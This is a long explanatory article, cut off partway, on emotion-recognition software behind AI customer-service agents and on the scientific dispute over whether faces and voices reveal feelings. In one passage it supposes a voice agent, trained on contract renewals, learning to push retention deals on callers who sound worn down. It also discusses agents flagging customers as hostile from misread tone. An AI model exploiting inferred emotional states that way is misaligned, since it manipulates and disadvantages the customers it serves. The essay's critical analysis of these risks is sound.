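# Should AI agents act on emotions inferred from faces and voices?

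## What it means to infer an emotion and act on it

In engineering, emotion recognition means automatically estimating what a person feels from visible or audible signals, mainly facial movements and tone of voice. Psychologists and computer-vision researchers began planning such systems together in the early 1990s, and call centres had commercial voice-analysis software by the mid-2010s. The software usually displayed a score or a warning, and a person decided what to do about it. AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions themselves, so an agent that talks to customers, credits accounts or transfers calls can act on the estimate before any human sees it.

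Suppose a phone company puts a voice agent on its billing line. A customer calls to dispute a charge that has appeared on two bills in a row. He talks fast, loudly and at a high pitch, and the agent's software scores him as 70% likely to be angry. The agent could slow down, offer him a discount, push a retention deal (a lower price in exchange for a longer contract), mark his record, or pass the call to a human. Which of these makes sense, if any, depends first on what the 70% is a probability of.

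### Felt, perceived and inferred emotion

The caller's felt emotion is what he actually feels, and usually the only evidence of it is his own report. Perceived emotion is what listeners say his voice expresses. Inferred emotion is the system's estimate, typically a probability or a score. Russell, Bachorowski and Fernandez Dols organize their review of facial and vocal expression around a similar distinction. They discuss the sender, whose emotion may cause the expression, separately from the receiver, whose response they regard as more than decoding a message.

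These can differ in an ordinary call. A caller who sounds angry may be afraid of falling behind on his rent, or he may be speaking loudly because he is standing beside a road. Ten supervisors who heard the recording might all say that he sounds angry, and a system trained on judgments like theirs would then predict their answer correctly but be wrong about what he feels.

Hume AI, which sells software for measuring vocal and facial expression, says it estimates what observers perceive. Its *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, which covers an older version of the product, explains that a score reflects how likely an average person would be to use that emotion word for the expression, and is "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing." The company's newer Audio Decision model takes a clip and a question and predicts the share of human raters who would choose each answer. In an example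 about sound quality in Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's announcements, the model predicted 63% for "bad" and 29% for "poor"; of eight human raters, six had chosen "bad" and two "poor". If a developer asks the same model whether a caller sounds angry, an answer of 70% means the model predicts that about seven in ten listeners would say yes.

In symbols, the system estimates

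P(a listener says "angry" | the recording) = 0.70,

while the phone company probably wants to know

P(the caller feels angry | the recording).

Inferring from someone's voice that they are angry requires evidence about how often people who sound angry are angry, and psychologists dispute how strong that evidence is.

Moods and physical states can produce signals similar to those of emotions. An emotion is usually brief and about something, such as a caller's anger at a charge. A mood can last for hours or days and need not be about anything, so a man who woke up irritable may snap at an agent that has done nothing wrong. Pain and fatigue are physical states, and the European Union's AI Act does not count them as emotions. But pain can lower the brows much as anger does, and a tired voice can sound sad.

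Product labels do not always follow these distinctions. Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* gives the example of a caller who complains of twenty minutes on hold and scores 0.68 for frustration, 0.34 for tiredness and 0.12 for interest. The scores add up to more than 1 because the system rates each label separately, so a person can score high on several at once. The differences between these states affect what an agent can usefully do. Correcting the bill may well end the anger, but it will do little for an irritable mood, and a caller in pain may mostly need the call to be short.

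### From a face to a score

A system that works from video first finds the face. *Facial expression*, by Hume AI, describes how the company's older face model does this. The model draws a box around each face and gives its confidence that the box contains a face. Developers can also request 468 landmark points that trace the face's shape. Hume AI reports errors at this step, with the software sometimes finding faces in shadows or reflections and sometimes counting one person as two after the lighting changes.

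The next step is to describe what the face is doing. One option is to code action units, which are movements of one or more facial muscles, such as lowering the brows. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed the standard scheme, the Facial Action Coding System, in the late 1970s, with 44 units. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, a history of how emotion psychology and machine learning came together, points out that coding a movement requires less inference than naming a feeling. Two trained coders can check each other on whether the brows are lowered, but calling the face "angry" is an interpretation. Ekman's earlier scheme had linked regions of the face directly to six emotions, based partly on the researchers' intuitions, which they tested by looking in a mirror and at each other.

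The other option is to train a neural network directly on the pixels, without named movements. The network learns its own intermediate quantities, called learned features, which need not correspond to any muscle. The developer doesn't have to code the movements in faces, but it is harder to see why a particular face scored high for anger.

In the last step, the system converts action units or learned features into scores for emotion labels. It learns to do this through training, which Campolo explains with an illustration from a 1992 report to the US National Science Foundation. A photograph of 30 by 30 pixels becomes 900 brightness values. The network combines them using weights that start out random, so its first answers are useless. The training procedure compares each answer with the correct label, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats until the errors stop falling.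 The labels in the illustration were "female" and "male", but emotion words can take their place.

The network learns to reproduce labels, so its output depends heavily on where the labels came from. For its current face model, Hume used more than 370,000 images from a collection called FaceMimic. Participants in six countries photographed themselves mimicking a reference expression, then rated their own and other people's pictures for emotional meaning and intensity. More than 13,000 raters supplied over a million ratings across the collection. These ratings are a large sample of perceived emotion, but they contain little information about felt emotion, because a person can mimic a scowl without being angry.

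### From a voice to a score

On the billing line, the software has only sound to work with. It first finds the stretches of speech and cuts them into pieces, whose size can change the score. Hume's older interface could score each word, each sentence, each utterance between pauses, or a whole conversational turn. A caller who barks the word "again" in an otherwise flat complaint might score high for anger on that word and much lower over the turn. A score of "70% angry" is therefore incomplete without the stretch of speech it refers to.

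The system then measures prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and voice quality of speech. Traditional systems compute features that engineers chose, such as average pitch, pitch range and speaking rate. Many newer systems run the audio through a neural network already trained on a large amount of speech, and use the network's internal values as features. A separate model may also score the words. Hume's older language model used up to 50 preceding words or word fragments as context, since the emotional tone of a phrase depends on what came before it.

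Some systems output scores for labels such as "anger" and "relief". Others place the speaker on two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). The scales need only two numbers and avoid forcing a voice into a category, but they lose distinctions that an agent may need, because anger and fear both combine unpleasant feeling with high arousal. Decagon's *What is emotion detection*, written by a seller of AI customer-service agents, gives a fast, high-pitched voice as a possible sign of anxiety or urgency. Either would fit the man with the disputed bill about as well as anger does.

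Hume's current interface uses hundreds of labels. According to Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API*, the interface scores each window of speech from 0 to 1 for more than 400 expressions and 190 vocal qualities, such as "monotone", and returns the scores that pass a cutoff. If fear is missing from the results, a developer knows only that it scored below the cutoff. The emotion-labelled part of the training data contains more than 210,000 recordings, totalling over 270 hours, and most of it is performed speech. As with the faces, the labels record what a voice conveys to listeners, and the performer may not have felt it.

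### Responding to tone without naming an emotion

Many voice agents run three separate programs in sequence. The first transcribes the caller's speech, the second, a language model, writes a reply to the transcript, and the third speaks the reply aloud. The transcript doesn't record tone, so "Great, another charge" reads the same whether the caller was joking or furious. Emotion scores can restore some of that lost information.

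A speech-to-speech model takes in sound as a sequence of numerical units and produces its reply as sound, so it receives the speaker's tone along with the words. If its training included enough spoken conversation, it can learn that people answer a shouted sentence differently from the same sentence spoken calmly, and it can answer accordingly. It doesn't need to label the speaker "angry" or score how angry they are to do this.

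Google sells a system of this kind to developers. Its *Live API capabilities guide* describes a setting called "affective dialog", which adapts the model's response style to the user's expression and tone. A developer turns it on with one line of configuration. The system returns audio and, on request, a transcript of each side of the conversation, but the guide describes no emotion score. The setting may affect more than style. An earlier Chinese-language version of the documentation, Google Cloud's *Live API*, said that the same words spoken differently could lead to a very different conversation.

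The network may well represent something like anger internally, but the phone company gets no figure to log, no threshold to raise after complaints, and nothing to show a customer who asks why the agent started speaking to him so slowly. The company can still test the agent from the outside by recording the same complaint in several tones of voice, playing each to the agent, and comparing what it does. Hume's own conversational product, EVI, is an intermediate case. Contrary Research's *Hume AI* describes it as returning speech together with transcripts that include measures of vocal expression.

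### From the estimate to the action

An emotion score affects an agent's behaviour only if something connects the two. The simplest connection is a rule that a person writes, such as "if anger exceeds 0.6, transfer the call." Hume designed its Audio Decision product with this use in mind. A developer types a question, such as "Does the customer sound frustrated?", receives probabilities for the permitted answers, and sets confidence thresholds that trigger business rules. The rule may be bad, but anyone at the phone company can read and change it.

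Another approach uses a language model. Hume AI suggests turning scores into a sentence, such as "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated", and adding it to the model's instructions. The agent then decides what to do based on that sentence, the transcript and any policies the company has given it. This approach is flexible, but it easily hides the uncertainty. Scores of 0.70 and 0.95 can both become "the caller sounds angry", and the model doesn't receive the original score.

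The connection can also come from training on results. Hume recommends that developers check which patterns of expression predict an outcome they care about, then use those measures to fine-tune the model or to run controlled comparisons between versions. In a tutoring program the outcome might be how well students do, and for the phone company it might be how many customers renew. An agent trained on renewals could learn to pitch the retention deal whenever a caller sounds worn down, even though nobody at the company wrote that rule or would have approved it.

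General-purpose tools now exist for this connecting step. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced a service that picks from a fixed set of answers in near real time, for example to route a request or choose the next action. The service accepts text, images and structured data, and works with the company's GPT-Live voice system. A developer could include an anger score in the structured data, although the announcement does not present the service as an emotion product.

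The score may add little to what the caller's words already convey. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Roy Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) uses the example of a written message from a customer who was charged twice for a subscription and wants a refund that day. A system has to work out from the text alone which team should take the request, how urgent it is, and whether the customer wants a refund. Those are most of the questions that matter in the billing call too, and the caller's words do much to answer them. His tone is mainly useful for deciding how to treat him in the meantime.

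An agent can take four kinds of action based on the estimate, and they differ in how much they can hurt someone the system has misread.

The agent can change its manner by slowing down, shortening its sentences and apologising for the trouble. Google's affective dialog setting is an example, at least by its description. The customer's bill and options stay the same, so if he was never angry, he has lost a little time and perhaps some patience.

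The agent can change what it offers. It might give a discount, which costs the company money, or a retention deal, which may earn it some. Two customers with the same disputed charge then get different terms because their voices differ, and the polite caller who would have liked ten dollars off never learns that it was available.

An agent can use an inferred emotion to make a decision about the person. In the phone line example, it marks the customer's record as "hostile"; it could also refuse him a refund because he sounds insincere. Such decisions can outlast the emotion, if he felt it at all. The next agent to open the file sees the mark but doesn't hear the road noise, and the customer probably doesn't know the mark exists. Hume AI lists job interviews among the uses of its product. A person still makes the decision there, but the product's measurements are used to highlight which moments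 in a candidate's answers that person reviews more closely.

The agent can also alert someone else, a use that sellers of call-centre software feature prominently. Decagon describes escalating a highly frustrated customer to a senior agent or a human representative, and Vonage's *5 Ways to Use Sentiment Analysis in Contact Centers* describes routing unhappy customers to staff who are good at calming people. A human who takes the call can find out within a sentence or two whether the estimate was right, a check that none of the other actions provides. The risk is that seeing the label first biases how they hear the customer. An alert can also become a decision about the customer if the phone company leaves "angry caller" in their file after the transfer.

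### From affective computing to the products of 2026

Researchers first wanted to automate this work because it took people so long. Ekman estimated in 1992 that a coder with roughly 100 hours of training needed an hour to code the facial movements in one minute of video. Campolo describes a meeting that year at which Ekman and computer-vision researchers considered using neural networks instead. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT, named the field a few years later. Her 1997 book *Affective Computing* covered computers that deliberately influence emotions as well as computers that recognise them, so acting on an inferred emotion was part of the field from early on.

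Call centres were a natural market for software that infers emotions, since they already recorded their conversations. MIT News' *Watch your tone* profiled Cogito, an MIT spinout whose software tracked patterns such as interruptions and rapid speech in live calls. The software gave its feedback to the human representative, who could act on it or ignore it. In products from 2025 and 2026, the feedback increasingly goes to another program.

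Hume's year shows how unsettled the business is. In January 2026 its chief executive, the psychologist Alan Cowen, left for Google DeepMind with several engineers as part of a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Hume shut its older measurement interface on 14 June, launched a replacement for voices and faces on 6 October, and added the Audio Decision product on 2 November. Hume AI's *About* now describes the business as a "data and evaluation layer" for voice AI, which makes companies that build voice models some of its main customers.

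Google also replaces its models quickly. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* advertises affective dialog on a model released on 12 December 2025 and due to be withdrawn on 13 December 2026. Google already directs developers to a successor, Gemini 3.8 Live. A phone company that tested how its agent reacts to raised voices would have to repeat the test within about a year, because the new model may react differently.

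Chinese companies are pursuing the same market with more emphasis on devices. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes a ring that monitors the wearer's emotional health and SoulX, a model that detects emotions and decides how to interact. The social-networking company Soul supplies SoulX to makers of robots and entertainment. A tutoring agent on show adjusted its wording and pace to the learner's emotional ups and downs. Another exhibit listened to a visitor speak and printed a "voice personality card" based on speed, rhythm, tone and emotion. Inferring what kind of person someone is from how they sound for a minute is a much bolder step. The reporter found that noise in the hall and visitors' passing expressions made the readings less stable and less accurate. Emotion data are also hard to label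 well in large quantities, according to the report.

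## Whether faces show what people feel

Software that scores faces learns from people's judgments of faces, so it can directly learn only perceived emotion. A company that wants to use it to know what a customer feels has to assume that faces show feelings. Most people assume this, and Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call it the common view in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found it in posters for preschool children, psychiatric tests, the training of US airport security officers and the marketing of emotion software. Microsoft told customers of one product that particular expressions communicate emotions such as anger and contempt "cross-culturally and universally".

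Spelled out, the common view is an argument:

1. People who feel an emotion usually make its characteristic expression. Angry people scowl.
2. People rarely make that expression for any other reason.
3. Both of these hold across cultures and situations.
4. So a face reveals a feeling, and someone who sees a scowl can conclude that the person is angry.

Barrett and colleagues test the argument with four criteria. Reliability is how often the expression accompanies the emotion. Specificity is whether it accompanies only that emotion. Generalizability is whether the results hold in other studies, populations and settings. Validity requires independent evidence that the people in a study were in the emotional state the researchers attributed to them. Barrett and colleagues want scientists to write "scowl" instead of "expression of anger" unless the facial movement does well on all four.

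### Three theories of what faces do

Basic emotion theory is the scientific theory closest to the common view. Its best-known advocate, Paul Ekman, held that some emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems such as threats, losses and contaminated food, and that each had its own signal. Some of the proposed signals may also help the person making them. For example, widening the eyes lets a frightened person see more of the scene, and wrinkling the nose reduces how much of a foul smell a person breathes in.

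The main evidence for the theory is that people in many countries match the same faces to the same emotion words. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) summarises a large meta-analysis of such studies. Western participants chose the expected word about 85% of the time, compared with 72% for participants from cultures less similar to the United States. Someone guessing among six words would be right about 17% of the time.

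Ekman also worked with the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had had little contact with the West. He read them short stories and asked them to show the face they would make in each situation. Thirty-four American students then watched videotapes of nine of the Fore and chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. For surprise (27%) and fear (18%) they did no better than chance. The first four results are hard to explain if expressions are purely local conventions.

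Ekman and his successors allow that people hide their feelings, follow local rules about what they may show, and have expressions that vary by region, somewhat as accents do. The theory therefore doesn't require every angry person to scowl. Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and others have since revised it to include 20 or more kinds of emotion that blend into one another, and signals that combine the face with the voice, gaze, head movements and touch. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. These changes make the theory more plausible, but weaken its support for a product that analyzes only faces.

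Constructionists, of whom Barrett is the best known, think that the brain builds each instance of emotion from past experience, the state of the body and the situation. On this theory, the word "anger" covers a varied set of events. A man who is angry with his boss may smile, and the same man may scowl at a jammed door, because each expression is useful in its situation. Basic emotion theorists treat such variation as something added to an underlying expression, but constructionists think no underlying expression exists.

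Barrett's favourite illustration is a photograph of Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her eyes are pinched shut and her mouth is wide open, and when the picture is cropped to her face, she looks terrified. Constructionism also fits what physiologists have found when they look for bodily changes that identify an emotion. Across hundreds of experiments, angry people's skin conductance (a measure of sweating) sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes didn't change.

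Alan Fridlund, Carlos Crivelli and others take a third position, the behavioural ecology view. They doubt that faces mainly show feelings, and think people move them to influence what others do next. On this view, a smile invites someone to cooperate and a scowl warns them off, whatever the person making it feels. The best evidence comes from situations where people have a feeling but not always an audience. Crivelli and his colleagues filmed judo fighters who had just won their matches and looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth. Many psychologists regard it as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, all while interacting with someone, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Whether a winner was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

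If Fridlund and Crivelli are right, an agent that sees a customer scowl learns something about what the customer wants from it. Suppose an agent handles a phone company's billing disputes by video. A customer might scowl to show that he won't accept a charge, while feeling calm. Even a very angry customer might not scowl if he doesn't think of the agent as an audience.

### How often angry people scowl

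Researchers test how reliably faces show emotion by trying to produce an emotion, usually with a film clip or a staged event, then asking participants what they felt and classifying their facial movements. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted expression in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression averaged .31.

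Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, examined how often emotions and their predicted facial expressions occurred together. The average rate was .13 when they counted only complete expressions and .23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

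The often-cited figure that people scowl in only 35% of cases of anger comes from this work. In Barrett's account, participants *partially* scowled about 35% of the time. News reports tend to leave out "partially", as the Ukrainian technology news site InternetUA does in *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). The 35% is therefore a generous count, which could include someone who lowered his brows but did nothing with his mouth.

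Barrett and colleagues use a standard under which 35% is weak evidence. The standard comes from Jonathan Haidt and Keltner, and under it 20% to 39% is weak, 40% to 69% is moderate and 70% to 90% is strong. Keltner is a leading basic emotion theorist, so the critics didn't invent the standard to make the theory fail. But Haidt and Keltner proposed it for studies in which people name the emotion in a face. Barrett and colleagues presume that it also suits studies of how people's faces move, and a defender of the theory could reasonably object to that.

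Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analysis. They point out that the association is up to 50% larger than the average finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects found in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. By the standards of the field, emotions clearly do affect faces. Barrett answers that an effect can be large by those standards and still leave room for many mistakes about individuals. A correlation of .30 means that differences in how strongly people feel account for about 9% (.30 squared) of the differences in how strongly they express it. Both sides have the numbers right. Witkower and colleagues show that a link exists, which matters for a theory of emotion, but judging one customer from one face requires a much stronger link.

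A defender can also say that laboratory emotions are mild and that stronger feelings would show more. According to Barrett and colleagues, studies outside the laboratory have mostly found similarly weak links. One exception is *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis that compared each player's own responses from point to point. The intensity of feeling and expression correlated at .58 for positive emotions after won points and .64 for negative emotions after lost points. Each one-point rise in the intensity of a positive feeling roughly doubled the odds of a positive expression, whether the players or outside coders judged the expression.

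These numbers are much better, probably in part because of the study's design. Comparing each player with herself removes differences in how much people show their feelings. The study also measured only whether feelings and expressions were positive or negative, which is easier than telling anger from fear. A phone company's agent usually has no record of how a customer's face looks when he is content to compare against.

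### How often people scowl for other reasons

To infer anger from a scowl, an observer needs the probability that a scowling person is angry, P(anger | scowl). Reliability is the reverse, the probability that an angry person scowls, P(scowl | anger). Even perfect reliability would not justify the inference, because P(anger | scowl) also depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry.

Suppose that 20 of 100 customers in the phone company's shop are angry, and that 35% of them, or 7, scowl. If only 2 of the other 80 customers scowl, then 7 of the 9 scowling customers, or 78%, are angry. If 8 of the other 80 scowl, perhaps because they are trying to read the small print, the figure falls to 7 of 15, or 47%, even though the same number of angry customers scowl. In both cases, a system that looks for scowls misses the other 13 angry customers.

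Researchers have collected little of the information that this calculation needs. Barrett and colleagues could give no overall figure for specificity, because most studies don't report how often an expression appeared without its emotion. Many of the individual results that do exist are about smiles. People can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they aren't happy, and they often produce one to show submission or friendliness. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a comment in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, reexamined the studies cited in an article that had defended the Duchenne smile as a reliable sign of positive emotion. It found none that clearly supported the idea that the smile indicates only felt happiness.

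Such mistakes can be very serious. In 2008, a Texas jury sentenced Melissa Lucio to death after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted eyes meant guilt. According to InternetUA, Barrett and her colleagues' conclusion that nobody can read guilt or feeling from a face helped stop Lucio's execution in 2022, although an appeals court declined this year to overturn the verdict.

Le Mau and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, tested reliability and specificity together. They used two books in which the photographer Howard Schatz gave well-known actors detailed scenarios to play. In one, a motorcyclist comes out of a bar as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The scenarios contained no emotion words, so actors couldn't simply frown in response to the word "sad". Northeastern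 Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* describes the procedure. The researchers kept 604 of the 731 photographs, excluding those in which a hand or an extreme head tilt hid the face. Without seeing the photographs, 839 volunteers rated the scenarios for 13 emotions, and the researchers used those ratings to assign each scenario to a category. Three trained coders recorded the action units in each face.

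A machine-learning analysis found that actors portrayed the same emotion with many different faces and used similar faces for different emotions. Under the simple form of basic emotion theory, the faces for anger scenarios should have resembled one another and differed from the faces for other emotions. Actors scowled in anger scenarios more often than chance would predict, but the scowl was not typical of anger.

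Barrett gives the highest specificity in the study as 0.52, for scowling in anger, and equates this with a false-positive rate of 48%. Taken literally, this would mean that actors scowled in 48% of the poses that weren't about anger, but in only roughly a third of the angry ones. The figure makes more sense if it means that about half of all the scowls appeared in poses of other emotions. A scowl alone was poor evidence of anger on either reading.

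The team then studied how viewers interpret such faces. One new group of 842 people rated the faces alone, and another of 845 rated each face together with its scenario. The ratings of the pairs followed the scenarios much more closely than they followed the faces.

Photographs of actors are an odd sample, though, since the actors were performing and a good actor may avoid an expression because it is obvious. Still pictures also leave out the timing of movements, as Barrett acknowledges, and the actors, scenarios and raters came from a fairly uniform culture. The study is strong evidence that skilled people can convey anger convincingly without the standard scowl, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary people do so when, for example, a bill is wrong.

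### Whether the pattern holds across cultures

The high agreement in studies like Ekman's depends partly on how researchers ask the question. In the meta-analysis with the 85% figure, 95% of the studies gave participants a short list of answers. Someone who sees a scowl and has to choose among six emotions can't answer "he is concentrating" or "he has a stomach ache". When researchers let people use their own words, agreement falls, and participants often give answers that aren't emotions.

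A short list of answers can also teach people during the experiment which one is expected. Researchers tested this by inventing vocal sounds and pairing them with emotion categories that the participants had no words for. Participants from the United States, China and the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, all learned to choose the "correct" sound well above chance. They did about as well as people in earlier studies of remote cultures had done with supposedly universal expressions. American children have likewise learned to call a puffed-up "blowfish" face by the made-up word "pax", about as consistently as they named the faces that Ekman considered universal.

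Studies of remote cultures get different results with other methods. In the 1960s Ekman photographed Fore people in Papua New Guinea going about their daily lives, and assigned an emotion to each picture using what he knew of the situation. Crivelli and his colleagues later showed the same photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who live in the same country. The islanders agreed with Ekman's labels no more often than chance, whether they used their own words or chose from a list of nine labels. They also read the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Ekman took it for fear.

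The evidence so far concerns what people see in faces. As of 2019, Barrett and colleagues had found no study that systematically measured how people in small, remote cultures move their faces when they feel something. The claim that people everywhere make the same faces when they feel the same emotions was therefore untested rather than disproved. Even in industrialised countries, the expressions people can make are a poor guide to the ones they do make. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants could copy photographs of all the standard expressions, but when they responded to scenarios instead, they clearly produced the predicted face only for happiness and surprise.

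The most ambitious evidence on the other side comes from a study in *Nature* that avoided both posed faces and short experiments. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2020) examined whether people around the world make similar faces in similar situations. They had English speakers in India label the expressions in 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, then trained a neural network on those labels to recognise 16 kinds of expression. A second network sorted three million videos from 144 countries into 653 contexts, such as weddings, weightlifting and fireworks, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. A check on whether the faces had influenced the context labels brought the total to about six million videos.

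The pattern was similar in all 12 world regions the researchers compared. Expressions that the network labelled "amusement" accompanied practical jokes, and those labelled "pain" accompanied weightlifting. Yasmin Anwar reported for UC Berkeley that the researchers estimated about 70% of the pattern was shared across regions, and that Keltner said the result supports Darwin's belief that facial expression of emotion is universal.

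Barrett objects mainly to the labels. The network learned what one group of English-speaking raters in India believed about expressions, then applied those beliefs to people worldwide. Nobody could check whether a person in a video felt amused or in pain. The raters also saw the surrounding scene, with a box around the face, so their labels may have reflected the situation as well as the expression. The researchers dropped a third of the labels from the final analysis, some because the network predicted them poorly.

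Despite the objection, something about faces does vary with the situation in similar ways in many places, unless scene cues in the labels created the pattern. If the categories had been called "type 1" to "type 16", the network would still have found type 4 at practical jokes in Brazil and in Japan. But the study can't show that the people in the videos felt what the labels name, so Fridlund could accept the finding almost as easily as Keltner does. Guests at a wedding may smile because they are happy, because a guest is supposed to smile, or because a camera is pointing at them.

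Cowen also had a financial interest in this line of research for several years. He later founded Hume AI, whose products measure expressions in many graded categories like those he and Keltner propose. The company's researchers have published large studies. In one, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 people in six countries imitated the faces in 4,659 photographs. They rated the resulting 423,193 expressions, in their own languages, for 48 emotions and mental states. Using a neural network, the researchers found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning in the ratings. The commercial interest is a reason to want other groups to repeat such results, though it doesn't make them wrong, and Barrett has a theory of her own to defend.

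Another of Cowen's studies, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, comes closer to measuring what people feel. It compared the faces of people in 45,231 videos, filmed as they reacted to things they were shown, with what they said they had felt. The people were in North America, Europe and Japan. The study found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the reported experiences. Its use of people's own reports addresses the complaint that nobody had asked the people in the videos, but it doesn't establish how often a given face would mislead. The drop from 28 dimensions to 12 may mean little because the two studies used different methods, though we would expect a drop if observers see finer distinctions in faces than the feelings behind them support.

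### What counts as knowing the feeling

Researchers have done less about validity than about any other criterion, because nobody has an independent way to establish what a person feels. No measurement of heart rate, sweating or brain activity has so far identified anger consistently across studies. Most researchers rely on what participants say about themselves, but people can misremember, lack the words, or fail to notice their own state.

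Researchers sometimes assume which emotion a situation produces. In a 1983 experiment, they gave babies a cookie, took it away, and observed that the babies scowled. Assuming the babies were angry, they concluded that seven-month-old infants can express anger. Members of the same team later decided that these facial movements went with distress in general.

Errors in self-reports and in the coding of faces make the correlation between feelings and expressions look smaller than it is. If repeated measurements of the feeling correlated at .8, and repeated measurements of the expression did too, an observed correlation of .30 would correspond to a true one of about .30 / √(.8 × .8), or .38. The real link may well be stronger than the meta-analyses suggest, though nobody knows by how much, and a correction of this size would not make a face a dependable sign of what someone feels.

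Researchers could avoid this problem by studying what expressions predict. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026) points out that scientists usually choose faces for their experiments because most people give them the same label. There is little evidence that people who make a face labelled "angry" then behave differently from people who don't. A phone company could collect such evidence about its own customers without deciding what anger is. It might find that a certain face often precedes a cancelled contract, but this wouldn't show what the customer felt.

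### Why more data have not settled it

Many researchers hoped that machine learning would settle the dispute, since a computer can examine millions of faces without a researcher's stake in a theory of emotion. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes an early attempt. In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The scores add up to 100%, so the software had divided her expression among the emotions on its list and could not report anything else, such as boredom.

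Barrett and several colleagues generalise this point in a *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* paper that Northeastern publicised in November 2026. They reviewed machine-learning studies by basic emotion theorists and by constructionists. According to InternetUA's summary, each group's models reproduced the assumptions and examples the researchers had built into them, so the studies couldn't show which theory was right.

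Researchers' choices of images, words and scenarios can shape what they find. If a researcher who believes in distinct emotions collects faces that look like good examples of them, asks raters to choose from a list of emotion words, and trains a model to predict the choices, the researcher will find distinct emotions. In another study, researchers searched the internet in six languages using many emotion-related words and downloaded seven million images of faces. Only 35 facial configurations appeared in all six languages. They made up less than 2% of the images, and none matched the standard expressions. Constructionists cite this result with approval, but it also depends on what people post online and which words the researchers searched for. Le Mau and colleagues likewise chose scenarios rich enough to elicit unusual faces.

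Basic emotion theorists had already loosened their methods in response to some of the earlier criticism. Cowen and Keltner asked participants to label photographs of faces and bodies, and compared the answers they gave using a list of 31 emotion words with those they gave using a box where they could type and choose from 600 terms. The answers didn't differ significantly. This is a good reply to the complaint about short lists, at least for those photographs. Barrett accepts that it loosens one constraint, but replies that the researchers still chose pictures that looked authentic to people who already believed in distinct emotions.

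The 2026 paper proposes that researchers analyse the same data, including voices, words and context as well as faces, under the rival theories. For example, they could record many people in everyday situations, ask them what they felt, and build two models from the data. One would be based on a fixed set of emotions, each with a typical expression that context can modify. The other would include no typical expressions and would treat context as part of what gives a face its meaning. Researchers would then test which model better predicts the reports of people who weren't in the training data.

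The two camps may not accept the result. *The theory of constructed emotion*, a constructionist reply to critics, argues that the theories "rest on incommensurate assumptions and require different methods of evaluation". If that is right, a shared data set is not enough, and both sides would also have to agree in advance on what the models should predict and how to score them. Predicting self-reports seems a reasonable choice, but a theorist who thinks people often misjudge their own emotions might reject it.

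The two camps in the debate over facial expressions are closer on the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a post on an internet forum, notes that a correlation between zero and one would refute both the view that faces and situations are unrelated and the view that they match perfectly. Every serious estimate falls in that range. Barrett and colleagues write that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. Keltner and Cordaro, from the other camp, write that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between particular muscle movements and every experience of an emotion.

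Researchers still disagree about why facial expressions match feelings so loosely. Some think people have typical expressions for emotions but often hide or modify them, while others think there are no typical expressions to begin with. An agent that sees a customer scowl on a video call can't tell which explanation is right, but it would be about equally unsure whether he is angry either way.

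## Whether voices show what people feel

On an ordinary phone call, the agent can hear the caller but not see them. There is a better physical reason to expect feelings to show in a voice than in a scowl, because speaking takes breath and muscle tension, and strong feelings change both. But good news, a cold and a noisy street also change them.

### How feelings get into the voice

Speech begins when air from the lungs makes the vocal folds open and close. The faster they do this, the higher the pitch. In anger, the muscles of the larynx tighten and the air pressure below the folds rises. *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (Juslin and Laukka, 2003) explains that higher pressure makes the voice louder and somewhat higher, and that anger also changes its timbre. Emotions can also alter the voice by changing how much saliva and mucus a person produces.

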